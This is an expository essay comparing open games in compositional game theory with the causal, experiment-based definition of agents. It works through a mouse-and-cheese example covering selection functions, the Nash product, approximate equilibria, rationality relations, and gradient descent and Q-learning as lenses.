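Once the modeller has connected every input and output, no context is left to vary, so the model is a set of strategy profiles with one best-response relation, which is an ordinary game. Ghani and colleagues state a theorem for games in which all players move at once. If the modeller places one maximising decision per player side by side and attaches any payoff function, the result has exactly the same strategy profiles and best responses as the textbook game.

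### Decisions without players

When Bolt and colleagues restate the theory, they use "agent" for a single decision piece. This works as long as each player makes only one decision.

In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci and colleagues give an example in which the equilibria depend on who makes which decisions. The game has three decisions, each between left and right. If three different people make them, going left everywhere is an equilibrium. The first and third person always receive the same payoff and would both gain by switching together, but neither gains by switching alone. If one person makes both the first and third decisions, that person can switch both at once, so going left everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. A theory that builds games from separate decisions gives the three-person answer by default.

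The 2016 decision piece also has a built-in goal, maximising the payoff, so a modeller can't reassign the choice without rebuilding the goal. Capucci and colleagues criticise this conflation of agents and decisions in the companion paper on categorical cybernetics.

### Arenas, selection functions and the Nash product

The 2021 papers give each open game two more connections. A strategy profile ω comes in from the player or players, and a reward goes out to them. Mathematically, the arena (everything except the players) is a parametrised lens, which is a lens whose forward and backward functions also involve these parameters:

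- play takes ω and x and returns a move y
- coplay takes ω, x and r and returns both a reward and a coutility s

Earlier versions left rewards implicit. Separating them from the payoffs that circulate in the arena lets the modeller choose how payoffs are turned into rewards. For example, if a game pays out money in each of ten rounds, the modeller can insert a lens that adds up the ten amounts. The player then receives only the total, so its preferences cannot depend on how the money was spread over the rounds.

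The theory then attaches a selection function to the strategies and rewards. The standard one is argmax, which returns every strategy with the highest reward. Bolt and colleagues mention minimising regret and the decision rules of behavioural economics as alternatives. Rewards don't have to be numbers, and in one of Ghani and colleagues' examples, each of two players receives the other's choice as the reward. A selection function that accepts an option only if the same option comes back describes a player who wants to match the other, without any utility to maximise.

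To find the equilibria, the modeller plugs a context (x, k) into the arena. This gives a function from strategy profiles to rewards, which the selection function uses to pick the acceptable profiles. For the mouse, the arena passes the chosen side forward as the move and the payoff back as the reward, so the function is k itself and the result is argmax k = {right}. This matches ordinary optimisation because the modeller chose argmax as the selection function. A selection function that accepted any option worth at least 0.25 would return both sides, and the mouse would be just as much a player.

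If there are several players, each has their own strategies, rewards and selection function. The Nash product, written ⊠, combines the selection functions. For two players with selection functions ε and η,

(ε ⊠ η)(k) = {(x, y) : x ∈ ε(k₁(−, y)) and y ∈ η(k₂(x, −))}

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, and k₁ and k₂ are their rewards. The dash marks the strategy that varies. The first player accepts or rejects x based on how their reward depends on x while y stays fixed. The second player does the same for y, with x fixed. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if both players accept.

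Suppose two mice move at once on a dry floor, with 6 grams of cheese on the right and 4 grams on the left. Mice that end up on the same side share its cheese equally. If both go right, each gets 3 grams but would get 4 by going left, so both reject their choice. If both go left, each gets 2 grams but would get 6 by going right, so both again reject their choice. If they go to different sides, neither gains by switching, since the mouse on the right would drop from 6 grams to 2 and the mouse on the left from 4 to 3. The Nash product of two argmax functions therefore accepts exactly the two profiles in which the mice separate, which are the game's Nash equilibria.

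One derives Nash equilibrium from individual preferences and a general way of combining them, without including it in the formula. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, emphasises this with the equation Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, where ⊗ is another symbol for the same product. With other selection functions, the same product gives the equilibria of players who don't maximise.

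Every arena with selection functions determines an open game as defined in 2016. That definition puts no conditions on the best-response relation, so it also allows relations that don't come from any set of players with selection functions.

### The textbook games it recovers

In their paper on game trees, Capucci and colleagues prove in three theorems that the new definition of a player gives the same answers as ordinary game theory in familiar cases. The first theorem covers normal-form games, which are tables of payoffs for players who move simultaneously. The arena passes the players' actions forward and the payoffs back, both unchanged, and the selection function is the Nash product of one argmax per player. The equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the table.

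The second theorem covers extensive-form games (game trees) with perfect information, meaning that every player can see all earlier moves. The translation works through the tree from the root. Each branching point becomes a single decision, followed by an operator called external choice, which combines the arenas for the branches into one. A player needs a strategy for every branch, because any of them might be reached, but receives a reward only from the branch actually played. The modeller then assigns all the decisions marked with a player's name to that player, and finally attaches the selection functions.

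The third theorem allows imperfect information. In poker, for example, a player can't tell apart two positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, so the player must make the same move in both. Capucci and colleagues first translate the tree as if everything were visible, then add a lens that copies one move to all the positions the player can't tell apart. The same method can represent two players who move simultaneously, using a tree in which the second player can't see the first player's move.

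An earlier proof for the perfect-information case took eight pages, and the imperfect-information result was new. Both results concern finite trees and players who don't randomise. They also cover only Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium that rests on the empty threat of a price war is still an equilibrium after the translation.

### Why players come last

The division into arenas and players has a price. Arenas combine freely, but selection functions do not.

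When two people each make one decision and each maximise a numerical reward, the Nash product combines their selection functions. If one person instead makes both decisions and receives both rewards, the original selection functions don't determine whether that person prefers rewards of 3 and 0 or of 2 and 2, because each function ranks only single numbers. The modeller has to make a further assumption about how the person trades off one reward against the other, for example that the person maximises their sum.

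A similar problem arises if the players decide which of two games to play. One can combine the two arenas, but neither arena specifies who chooses. Capucci and colleagues give an example in which the players vote, and they play a default game if there is no majority. Each player's strategy is then a vote and a plan for each game.

They therefore recommend building the whole arena first, including any changes in who makes which decision, and only then giving each player a selection function on their final set of strategies. This is often easy in practice, because argmax makes sense on any set of strategies with numerical rewards, but using it is still the modeller's choice. They would like a mathematical account of why argmax applies so uniformly, since that might allow preferences to be carried along automatically as arenas are combined. For now, the framework is more compositional in its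 treatment of arenas than of players.

### Chance and private information

The definitions so far can represent the mouse's slippery floor only as an average worked out in advance. They can't represent players who randomise, or who know things that others don't. Bolt and colleagues extend open games to cover all three cases, which requires changing both lenses and contexts.

A modeller can't simply replace the functions in a lens with random ones, because when two lenses are joined, the backward function of the combined lens reruns the first forward function to recover what the second piece observed. An ordinary function gives the same answer each time. But if the first piece is the ice, rerunning it makes the mouse slip again, and the two runs would disagree about where the mouse is with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Joining three such lenses can then give different results depending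 on which two the modeller joins first.

Bolt and colleagues solve this with a kind of lens whose forward function outputs a move and a private record of what happened. The backward function works from that record. Two lenses count as the same if they differ only in how they split the processing of the record between the two functions.

A context must also include the connection between what a player sees and what it can't see. In the job market example, the firm sees whether a worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working (a payoff of 3 if hired) or lazy (−2). If everyone goes to university, a degree leaves the probability that the worker is hard-working at one half, so the expected payoff from hiring is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If only hard workers go, the payoff from hiring a worker with a degree is 3. A context that contained only the degree and a fixed payoff for each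 decision would leave out how the degree relates to the worker's type.

A context for a Bayesian open game consists of a set of hidden states, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations, and a function from hidden states and moves to random payoffs. The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who modelled private information as a random draw that each player sees only part of. Players then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Bolt and colleagues show that the equilibria of their open games are the Bayesian Nash equilibria, which are the standard equilibria for games with private information. They also show that the more obvious generalisation of a context, which leaves out the hidden states, breaks side-by-side composition.

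A Bayesian model of the mouse can have separate components for the ice and the cheese. The mouse still goes right, but the modeller can now replace the ice without recalculating everything by hand.

Researchers used to have to prove again, after each change of this sort, that the new open games could be joined together. Atkey, Kupke and colleagues say in *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021) that this work had discouraged some researchers from trying alternative definitions. They instead build the definition in layers, starting with lenses or something similar, then adding a test for equilibrium, and then adding strategies. If each layer meets certain local conditions, the resulting games are guaranteed to combine properly. The method covers versions with randomised strategies, versions that use best responses, and some that nobody had studied before.

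### Putting the players inside the game

The 2021 papers introduced "open games with agency". In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (2023), Capucci, who co-wrote both, objects that these games have no agents. Under the general theory in the categorical cybernetics paper, an agent should be a system plugged into the arena, but a selection function is only a label on the arena's parameters. The modeller runs the game, extracts a function from strategies to rewards, and applies the selection function to it from outside the game. In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes what exists within the world of a story, such as dialogue but not a voiceover. Capucci likewise wants the players' reasoning to be part of the game.

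Capucci first changes what travels backward. In the earlier versions, a player receives the payoff for what actually happened. But to judge a strategy, a player also has to know the payoffs of the alternatives, so Capucci sends back the entire payoff function. The mouse receives both numbers, 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. In a variant he finds more convincing, it receives the differences from its current payoff, so a mouse going left learns that switching would gain it 0.40.

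This also makes the coplay function easier to understand, because the modeller no longer has to specify it separately. Once the modeller has described how moves lead to outcomes, there is a standard way to turn a payoff function on outcomes into one on earlier moves.

The second change turns each player into a lens. Going forward, the lens passes the player's strategy to the arena. Going backward, it takes the payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would be willing to move to. With several players, an operation that Capucci calls the Nashator first splits the joint payoff function into one function per player, each with the other players' strategies held fixed.

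Without the Nashator, the players would receive the joint function and could consider changing their strategies together, as a coalition. Capucci observes that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but no standard way to form one, since its members would have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. The same obstacle prevents selection functions from combining freely.

The finished game is a map from each strategy profile to the profiles the players would move to. For the single mouse, both left and right lead to right. For the two mice with 6 and 4 grams of cheese, it looks like this:

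| Current choices | Where the mice would move |
|---|---|
| both right | both left |
| both left | both right |
| first right, second left | no change |
| first left, second right | no change |

Capucci proves that, for normal-form games, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is among the profiles the map sends it to. The map also captures behaviour that a list of equilibria would leave out. For example, two mice that start on the same side and keep responding to each other's last move will swap sides together forever. The map also makes players look much more like systems trained by gradient descent, which Capucci describes in nearly the same terms.

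He acknowledges two drawbacks of the simple version he presents. Every game has to use the same type of payoff, which is awkward when joining games with different numbers of players, and each player can see everybody's payoffs. He expects a more elaborate version to fix both. His players carry out their own analysis, but the modeller still supplies the selection function that drives it.

### Players who are nearly right

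Real decision-makers rarely find the exact maximum, and payoffs are rarely known exactly. Ghani adapts the definition of a player to allow for this. Given any selection function and a tolerance ε, he defines a looser function that selects an option if the original would select it for some payoff function within ε of the true one at every point.

With a tolerance of 0.2, the looser version of argmax accepts left for the mouse on the ice, because raising k(left) from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowering k(right) from 0.70 to 0.50 makes the two sides equally good. The traditional definition, which accepts any option within ε of the best, would need a tolerance of 0.4 to accept left. Ghani proves that for finite sets of options the two definitions never differ by more than this factor of two. His version has the advantage of working for any selection function, including those of players who don't maximise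 anything.

Loosening also respects the Nash product when the sets of options are finite, meaning that loosening the combined selection function gives the same result as loosening each player's selection function and then combining them. Ghani had not expected this, since an approximate solution to a structured problem needn't have any structure. When both of the hungry mice go right, each gets 3 grams and could have had 4. An error of half a gram in the payoffs would be enough for either mouse to accept its choice, so both going right is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.5. Checking each mouse separately is enough to establish this.

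For games joined end to end, Ghani proves only one direction of the corresponding result. If the lenses do not magnify differences in the payoffs they pass back, every approximate equilibrium of the whole game consists of approximate equilibria of its parts. He thinks the converse probably cannot be proved, because a small error in the payoffs that reach an early player may not correspond to any small error in the final payoffs. Replacing one component of a sequential game with a similar one can therefore change the whole game more than it changes the component, although Ghani reports that the increase is bounded.

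## Is having a best-response function the same as adapting to changed mechanisms?

The two ideas are close but not the same. A best-response function lists what a player would accept in every context. In Kenton and colleagues' sense, a system adapts if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts that an experimenter can bring about. A compositional modeller therefore writes down in advance what a causal experimenter tries to discover. But the entries in a best-response function can all be the same, so a player can have a complete one and never adapt.

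The derivation below starts from the two definitions and doesn't rely on any published comparison of them.

### From a changed mechanism to a changed payoff function

Suppose an experimenter changes the ice (p) or the cheese (q) and lets the mouse find out. The mouse wants cheese, so it cares only about k, the chance of finding some on each side. In an open game, k is the mouse's payoff function as a player. On the original ice, moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 lowers k(right) from 0.70 to 0.30 and raises k(left) from 0.30 to 0.70. For the mouse, then, an intervention on a mechanism is a change of payoff function.

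Write m for the settings of the mechanisms, K(m) for the payoff function they produce, and s for the mouse's selection function. The mouse's response then has two steps:

m → K(m) → s(K(m))

Capucci and colleagues find the equilibria of an open game in the same two steps. A causal experimenter sees only the settings and the behaviour. Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from a mechanism to the mouse's decision rule if two settings that differ only in that mechanism lead to different behaviour.

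A selection function can return several options, but a real mouse takes only one of them. Kenton and colleagues break exact ties by assuming a fixed order of preference. The same method works for any selection function if the player always takes the first acceptable option in its order.

The cutting tests also translate. Cutting the mouse's choice off from its effects makes every option equally good, so the payoff function becomes flat. To pass, the mouse must stop responding to the cheese, which means that it must do the same thing in every flat context. The algorithms therefore recognise a player like the mouse, whose only utility has no further effects, under two conditions:

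- Its choice differs between two contexts that the experimenter can produce by changing how the utility arises.
- Its choice is the same in all the flat contexts that the experimenter can produce.

The words "can produce" matter because a payoff function on two options can be any pair of numbers, but one piece of cheese always gives a pair that adds up to 1. A satisficing mouse accepts any side offering at least a 0.5 chance of cheese. When the two chances add up to 1, it accepts exactly the same sides as a maximiser, so no experiment with the ice and a single piece of cheese can distinguish the two mice.

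To tell the maximiser from the satisficer, the experimenter could dry the floor and put out two pieces of cheese, so that the chance of cheese is 0.9 on the right and 0.6 on the left. The maximiser then accepts only the right, while the satisficer accepts both sides and stays on the left if it tries that first. The modeller already knew that the two differ, because they have different selection functions.

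### Rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues use a rationality relation to describe how the rule for a decision may depend on other mechanisms. For each setting of those mechanisms, the relation lists the rules that the agent might adopt. In the standard case, these are the rules with the highest expected utility given everyone else's rules. An outcome of the game is rational if it satisfies the relation for every decision. When each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes under the standard relation are the Nash equilibria.

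Hammond and colleagues call a mechanism relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of acceptable rules. The condition for an arrow in Algorithm 1 has the same form, but there an experimenter compares actual behaviour instead of sets of acceptable rules. With p = 0.75, changing q, which governs the cheese's location, from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarges the maximiser's set from "right" to "right or left". If the mouse breaks ties by going right, its behaviour stays the same.

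Any selection function that always accepts something yields a rationality relation, r(m) = s(K(m)). The reverse can fail. The settings p = 0.75, q = 0.9 and p = 0.25, q = 0.1 both give the mouse a 0.70 chance of cheese on the right. A rationality relation can describe a mouse that goes right in one case and left in the other, perhaps because it dislikes very slippery ice. A selection function that receives only the chances of cheese can't do this, because its input is the same in both cases. The modeller would have to add the state of the ice to the rewards. With rich enough rewards, a selection function can reproduce any rationality relation.

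The two kinds of relation also differ in whether an acceptable choice must always exist. Hammond and colleagues require at least one acceptable rule for every setting. Capucci and colleagues allow any set of pairs of options and payoff functions, including one that leaves some payoff functions without an acceptable option. For example, a mouse that requires at least a 0.8 chance of cheese accepts neither 0.70 nor 0.30, so its game has no equilibrium, although an actual mouse would still do something that an experimenter would record.

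A rationality relation belongs to a single decision, while a selection function covers all of a player's strategies. An agent with two decisions can satisfy both of its rationality relations even if it would gain by changing the two decisions together.

The strictness of the relation can affect which arrows appear. In the job market example, suppose that the firm hires only graduates. A hard-working person then gets 4 by going to university and a lazy one gets 3, while either gets 0 by not going. If both types exist, the worker's only best rule is to go whether hard-working or lazy. If everyone is hard-working, "go if hard-working, stay away if lazy" does equally well, because the second half never applies. Changing the proportion of hard workers therefore changes the set of best responses, and Hammond and colleagues draw an arrow from that proportion to the worker's rule.

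The arrow disappears if the worker's rule must be best in every situation, including those that never arise. Kenton and colleagues assume this standard. Joining open games together only requires the rule to be best in situations that do arise, so their equilibria can include empty threats. So even for players who maximise, the default best-response function of an open game can change where Kenton and colleagues would see no adaptation.

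### Maximisers, and players that always do the same thing

The two frameworks agree most closely on a maximiser. The mouse, for example, switches sides when the cheese moves. In flat contexts, where both sides are equally good, it accepts both, so its fixed order for breaking ties sends it the same way every time.

An experiment can fail to show that a maximiser adapts if it changes the wrong mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to anything the other prisoner does, so changing one prisoner's rule never changes the other's. An experimenter who could change only those rules would find no arrows and conclude that nobody was making a decision. A fine of 2 for defecting would reveal that both prisoners are agents, because both would start to cooperate. With the fine, defecting would yield 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperating would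 yield 2 and 0 respectively.

Now take a selection function that returns "right" whatever the payoffs. Capucci and colleagues' definition allows it, so this mouse is a legitimate player. With the original ice and cheese it goes right, as a maximiser would, and the two mice give the game the same equilibrium. But the constant mouse fails the first of the two conditions in every experiment, so Algorithm 2 labels its choice a chance variable. It is in the same position as the rock in the pipe. (A trained system with a frozen policy is also a constant player, although the process that trained it may not be.)

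Causal models exclude constant players only when the labels that mark decisions have to come from experiments. Hammond and colleagues note that their relations could describe agents that randomise at every decision, and suggest treating the relations as setting a degree of rationality. If every decision rule ignores all the other mechanisms, all the arrows between mechanisms disappear, but the decisions are still decisions because the modeller labelled them at the start. In this respect their approach is closer to compositional game theory than to *Discovering Agents*, which gets its labels from experiments.

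### Adapting without maximising

A mouse that hates cheese and always picks the side where it is less likely to find any adapts as reliably as a mouse that loves cheese. When the cheese moves, this mouse moves the other way. In flat contexts, both sides are equally bad, so it stops responding. The arrow from the cheese to its decision rule passes both cutting tests, and Algorithm 2 produces the same game graph for both mice, with the meal labelled as the utility.

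The label shows which variable the agent responds to for its own sake, but not which values of that variable it prefers. An analyst has to infer the preference from the experimental results by checking which way the mouse went. In an open game, the modeller has to specify the preference at the outset, by choosing a selection function that returns the lowest payoff or by reversing the sign of the payoffs.

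Satisficers are harder to recognise. Suppose a mouse accepts any side that gives it at least a 0.25 chance of cheese. On the original ice, with p = 0.75, choosing a side that never has cheese still gives it a 0.25 chance, because it sometimes slips to the other side. Both sides are always acceptable, so the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. On a dry floor it does respond, though later than a maximiser would. The table shows where four mice go on a dry floor, assuming that any mouse with a free choice goes right.

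| Player | q = 0.9 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximiser | right | left | left |
| satisficer (0.25) | right | right | left |
| cheese-hater | left | right | right |
| constant | right | right | right |

Algorithm 1 would find the satisficer's arrow, because it tries every setting of the ice while varying the cheese. An experimenter who varied only the cheese would miss it.

The second condition can cause more trouble. Suppose someone tilts the floor so that the mouse always slides into the right-hand square, whatever it chooses. Both options are now worth q. At q = 0.9, the satisficer is content and heads right. At q = 0.1, neither option is good enough, so the result depends on what the mouse does when dissatisfied. If it still heads right, it passes the test. If it starts running back and forth at random, its rule has changed in response to the cheese even though its choice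 doesn't affect where it ends up. The arrow then fails the test, and Algorithm 2 labels the choice a chance variable.

The assumptions of Theorem 1 exclude this mouse because it doesn't maximise. But the mouse seems to meet the weaker conditions under which Kenton and colleagues expect Algorithm 2 to find a decision. The meal matters to it, the experimenter can change which side is best, and the mouse can learn of the change. Those conditions probably also need to cover what the agent does when nothing depends on its choice. This matters in practice because animals commonly search more widely when they are hungry, and a learning program might likewise explore more when its rewards are low.

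### A player whose choice never affects its own payoff

Kenton and colleagues' example of two agents, Red and Blue, shows how an arena can make a maximiser look like a constant player. In a version with numbers, Red hides cheese for Blue on the left or on the right. Blue knows Red's rule but can't see where the cheese is, and chooses a side. Blue gets 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise. Red gets 1 if Blue goes right, where Blue's weight opens a hatch with food for Red, and 0 if Blue goes left.

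As an open game, this is two maximisers side by side. The Nash product holds Blue's choice fixed when it evaluates Red's. Red gets 1 if Blue goes right and 0 if Blue goes left, wherever the cheese is, so Red accepts both hiding places. Blue accepts only the side with the cheese. The game therefore has two equilibria, one with the cheese and Blue both on the right and one with both on the left. Red prefers the first but cannot bring it about by changing only its own choice.

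In the causal framework, the same flatness means that Red is not identified as an agent. No change to the hatch or to Blue's rule gives Red a reason to hide the cheese elsewhere, so there are no arrows into Red's rule. Algorithm 2 therefore labels Red's choice and payoff as chance variables. It still labels Blue correctly, because Blue responds to where the cheese is worth finding.

So Red and the constant mouse produce the same experimental result for different reasons. The constant mouse's selection function ignores payoffs, while Red's is ordinary but receives only flat payoff functions in this arena. Moving both players to another arena would reveal the difference, because Red would maximise there and the constant mouse would still go right. The mechanism interventions that Kenton and colleagues use can't reveal it, because they change how a variable depends on its existing causes without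 adding new ones. Red's choice is not a cause of Red's payoff, so no setting of the hatch can make it one.

Compositional game theory couldn't match the causal definition of an agent just by banning constant selection functions, because whether a player adapts depends on both the selection function and the arena.

If the arena is changed so that Blue sees where the cheese is before choosing, the causal method identifies both Red and Blue as agents, because Red's choice now affects Red's payoff through Blue's choice. Suppose Blue's strategy is to go to the cheese. Red's payoff is then 1 for hiding it on the right and 0 for hiding it on the left, so Red hides it on the right. If Blue came to dislike cheese, Red would hide it on the left.

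Red might also influence Blue without being seen. Over many rounds, Red could keep hiding the cheese on the right until Blue learned to go there. The assumptions of Theorem 1 rule this out, but dropping them wouldn't be enough for Algorithm 1 to identify Red as an agent. To test whether Red responds to the hatch, the experimenter holds all the other mechanisms fixed, including Blue's rule, and tells the agents so. Red could gain only by changing Blue's rule, so it would have no reason to respond in this test, however strategically it acted when that rule could change.

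A compositional modeller can represent this kind of influence by changing the wiring so that Red commits to a strategy and Blue observes the commitment, but the modeller must first suspect that the influence exists.

### Players that are nearly optimal

The maximisers discussed so far have been exact. Under Ghani's definition, a maximiser with tolerance ε and finitely many options accepts any option whose payoff is within 2ε of the best, since an error of ε in each payoff could account for the difference. Hammond and colleagues say that their rationality relations can also describe agents of limited rationality, such as those that stop once changing their policy would gain them no more than some small amount.

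Agents are harder to identify when they choose only near-optimally. The mouse's two options differ in value by |(2p − 1)(2q − 1)|. On the original ice, the difference is 0.4 whether the cheese is at q = 0.9 or q = 0.1. A mouse with a tolerance of 0.2 accepts both sides in both cases, so it may stay on the right when the cheese moves to the left, and the experiment that identified the exact maximiser can fail to identify this mouse. With a tolerance of 0.25, the mouse would never have to switch on this ice, wherever the cheese was placed.

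The remedy is to increase the difference in value between the options. On a dry floor the difference is 0.8, so a mouse with a tolerance of 0.2 has to follow the cheese. In general, the experimenter needs two contexts in which different options are best, each by more than 2ε. The proof of Theorem 1 already uses the largest possible difference, with one option worth 1 and the other 0, so that part of the argument would still work for any tolerance below 0.5.

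The experiment may also give false results, because Kenton and colleagues' fixed order of preference settles only exact ties. A nearly optimal mouse is free to choose either side over a range of settings, and within that range it could change sides because of the weather. An experimenter might then draw an arrow based on a switch the mouse had no reason to make, or reject a real arrow because the mouse kept switching after its choice had stopped mattering. Applying the fixed order to every acceptable option avoids both errors. The mouse then goes right until the left is better by more than 2ε, and it always goes right in flat contexts.

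A nearly optimal player is easier to recognise than a satisficer for this reason. It judges each option against the best one available, so it accepts them all when they are equally bad, whereas a satisficer judges them against a fixed standard and can reject them all. The tilted floor can distinguish the two, but on a dry floor they can look almost identical. With a tolerance of 0.2, the nearly optimal mouse leaves the right-hand side when q falls below 0.3, and a satisficer with a standard of 0.25 leaves when it falls below 0.25.

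Ghani's definition also has a natural reading in the causal framework. On the original ice, a mouse that thinks q is 0.5 when it is 0.9 believes that both sides offer a 0.5 chance of cheese. The true chances are 0.70 and 0.30, so its payoff function is off by 0.2. An apparent tolerance of 0.2 could therefore be exact maximisation by a mouse that is still learning where the cheese is. More rounds would correct the mouse's beliefs but wouldn't remove a real tolerance, so an experimenter who sees no response should wait before concluding that the mouse is indifferent to small gains.

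Ghani then defines a distance between selection functions. Two of them are within ε of each other if each accepts only options that the other would accept after being loosened by ε. If a player always accepts at least one option and is within ε of a maximiser, every option it accepts is within 2ε of the best. It must therefore change its behaviour whenever the experimenter can make different options win by more than 2ε. A constant player, such as one that always goes right, is infinitely far from a maximiser, because no amount of loosening makes it accept left. The two behave identically in the mouse's original world, but the distance covers every context, including those that no experiment has produced.

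Algorithm 1 examines one decision rule at a time and holds the others fixed. By Ghani's results, this is also a sound way to check tolerances when players act side by side and have finitely many options, but it is less safe when they move in sequence.

### Existing comparisons

Hammond and colleagues' review of related work doesn't discuss open games, although it covers other mathematical treatments of games, including some that computer scientists developed to give meaning to programs running in parallel. When Fox (2024) restates the causal theory in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, the comparisons don't include open games either. Both works focus mainly on game trees and settable systems, a type of causal model in which each variable has two versions, one for the value it takes in response to other variables and one for the value someone sets.

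Unlike both frameworks, settable systems specify the algorithm by which an agent picks its action and the procedure that picks one equilibrium from several. A rationality relation or a selection function specifies only which choices are acceptable. Fox thinks settable systems may be better for studying the details of a machine learning process, but finds them unsuited to games with several possible equilibria.

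Game trees connect the two frameworks indirectly. Hammond and colleagues give a procedure for turning an influence diagram with several agents into a game tree, and prove that it preserves the Nash equilibria. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* turns finite game trees into arenas with players, again preserving the Nash equilibria. A finite game with no chance events and no randomising players can therefore be converted from a game graph into an open game with the same equilibria.

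Converting a causal diagram to a game tree and then to an open game loses the ability to rule out empty threats. Hammond and colleagues can rule out more of these threats in a diagram than in the corresponding tree, because they can identify more self-contained subgames, but the open game uses plain Nash equilibrium, which rules out none. The conversion to a tree also removes the arrows between mechanisms because, as Fox points out, a game tree doesn't explicitly represent how one decision rule depends on another. The modeller can recover these arrows from the open game by varying the payoffs and the other players' strategies and applying the selection functions to the results. This amounts to running the causal experiments on paper, with results already determined by the choice of selection functions.

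## Is the agent the trained system or the process that trained it?

Kenton and colleagues would usually count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. A program whose training has stopped no longer changes its policy when the world changes. Compositional game theory treats the trained program as a component with adjustable settings, and the training rule as something a modeller can attach to those settings. Language models are a harder case for both frameworks, because they can change what they do while their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same.

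### Thermostats and frozen policies

The thermostat with the rewired heater is an agent only together with its creation process, because its designers would have responded to the change and the device doesn't. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learnt policy, because most learnt policies would change only if someone retrained them in the new environment.

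Suppose a program playing the mouse trains on the original ice and cheese until it always goes right, and then its engineers freeze its weights.

| Situation | Policy | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| training world (q = 0.9) | right | 0.70 |
| cheese moved (q = 0.1), weights frozen | right | 0.30 |
| cheese moved (q = 0.1), program retrained | left | 0.70 |

Moving the cheese is a pre-policy intervention if done before training and a post-policy intervention if done afterwards. To find the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule, an experimenter must train the program from scratch for each position of the cheese and compare the resulting policies. This tests the program and its training together, even if the diagram shows only the program.

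*Discovering Agents* gives an example in which leaving the creation process out of a model changes which variable is labelled as the decision. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three variables, Algorithm 2 labels the blueprint as the decision and correctness as the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and its mechanism then covers everything that determined which thermometer was built, including the designer's choices. Similarly, an analyst who models a trained program without its training may attribute the training's adaptability to the program.

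Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, though they admit that having to consider that process may seem inconvenient. The frozen program, for example, goes right wherever the cheese is now, because the cheese was usually on the right during training.

### Gradient descent as a controller

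In their paper on categorical cybernetics, Capucci and colleagues describe a neural network as a parametrised lens, the same kind of object as an arena. In the forward pass, the network computes a prediction from its weights and an input, and saves the input. In the backward pass, it takes a change in the output and uses the saved input to compute the corresponding changes in the weights and the input. The change in the input then becomes the change in the previous layer's output.

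Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a network, is another lens, and the modeller attaches it to the weights. Its forward function hands the current weights to the network unchanged. Its backward function produces new weights:

(w, ∇w) ↦ w − α∇w

Here w is a weight, ∇w is the slope of the error as w increases, and α is the step size. If α is negative, the same formula changes w in the direction that increases the error. Capucci and colleagues use this to describe two networks trained against each other.

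Suppose the program has a single weight w, the probability that it goes right. In the original world it misses the cheese with probability 0.30w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.70 − 0.40w. The slope is −0.40, so with α = 0.5 each update adds 0.2 to w. Starting from 0.5, the weight goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, where it stops because a probability can't exceed 1.

When the cheese moves, the chance of missing it becomes 0.30 + 0.40w and each update subtracts 0.2. Five updates take w from 1 to 0, and the chance of finding cheese climbs from 0.30 through 0.38, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.70. If α is 0, the backward function returns the old weight every time and the program stays at 0.30. (A real program would have to estimate the slope from its rewards.)

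Weights correspond to strategies in a game, the gradient to the reward, and the update rule to the selection function. But a selection function uses the whole payoff function to determine which strategies are acceptable, while gradient descent uses only the slope around the current weights to determine which weights to try next. Capucci and colleagues observe that machine learning models the updating explicitly, while game theory goes straight to the equilibrium. In the example, both approaches give the same result. In larger networks, gradient descent can settle on weights that are better than their near neighbours but that argmax would not select.

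A modeller can therefore describe the program at three stages without changing the arena. The modeller attaches gradient descent to describe a program that is still learning, or argmax to describe one that has learnt perfectly in whatever world it is in. To describe the frozen program, the modeller fixes the weights and attaches nothing, which leaves a component with only one strategy.

Real update rules can also cause problems for the causal test. Suppose someone tilts the floor so that the program always slides to the right, whatever it chooses. One simple rule strengthens whichever action the program has just taken, in proportion to the reward. If there is always cheese on the right, the rule strengthens every action the program takes, and the weight drifts at random, often until the program strongly favours one side. If there is never any cheese, the weight never moves. So the final policy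 depends on the cheese even though the choice has no effect, and the arrow from the cheese fails the second cutting test. Actor-critic systems largely avoid this because they subtract the critic's estimate of the reward before updating the actor, and in both cases the difference is close to zero once the critic has learnt what to expect.

### Where the agent sits in reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Jules Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto divide a learning system into a model, an agent and an environment. The model is a lens whose forward function turns the current parameters into a policy and whose backward function turns experience into a target for updating them. An update rule and a set of starting parameters close off one side of the model. The agent is on the other side, between the model and the environment, and acts according to the policy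 it receives.

In Q-learning, a standard method, the parameters are a table of estimated values. After training in the mouse's original world, the table would contain about 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left, and the forward function would read off the policy "go right". Each new result moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the target:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × target

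With α = 0.1, one trip to the right that finds no cheese lowers the entry for right from 0.70 to 0.63. If the cheese moves for good and the program sometimes tries the left, the entry for right approaches 0.30 and the entry for left approaches 0.70, and the policy reverses when they cross.

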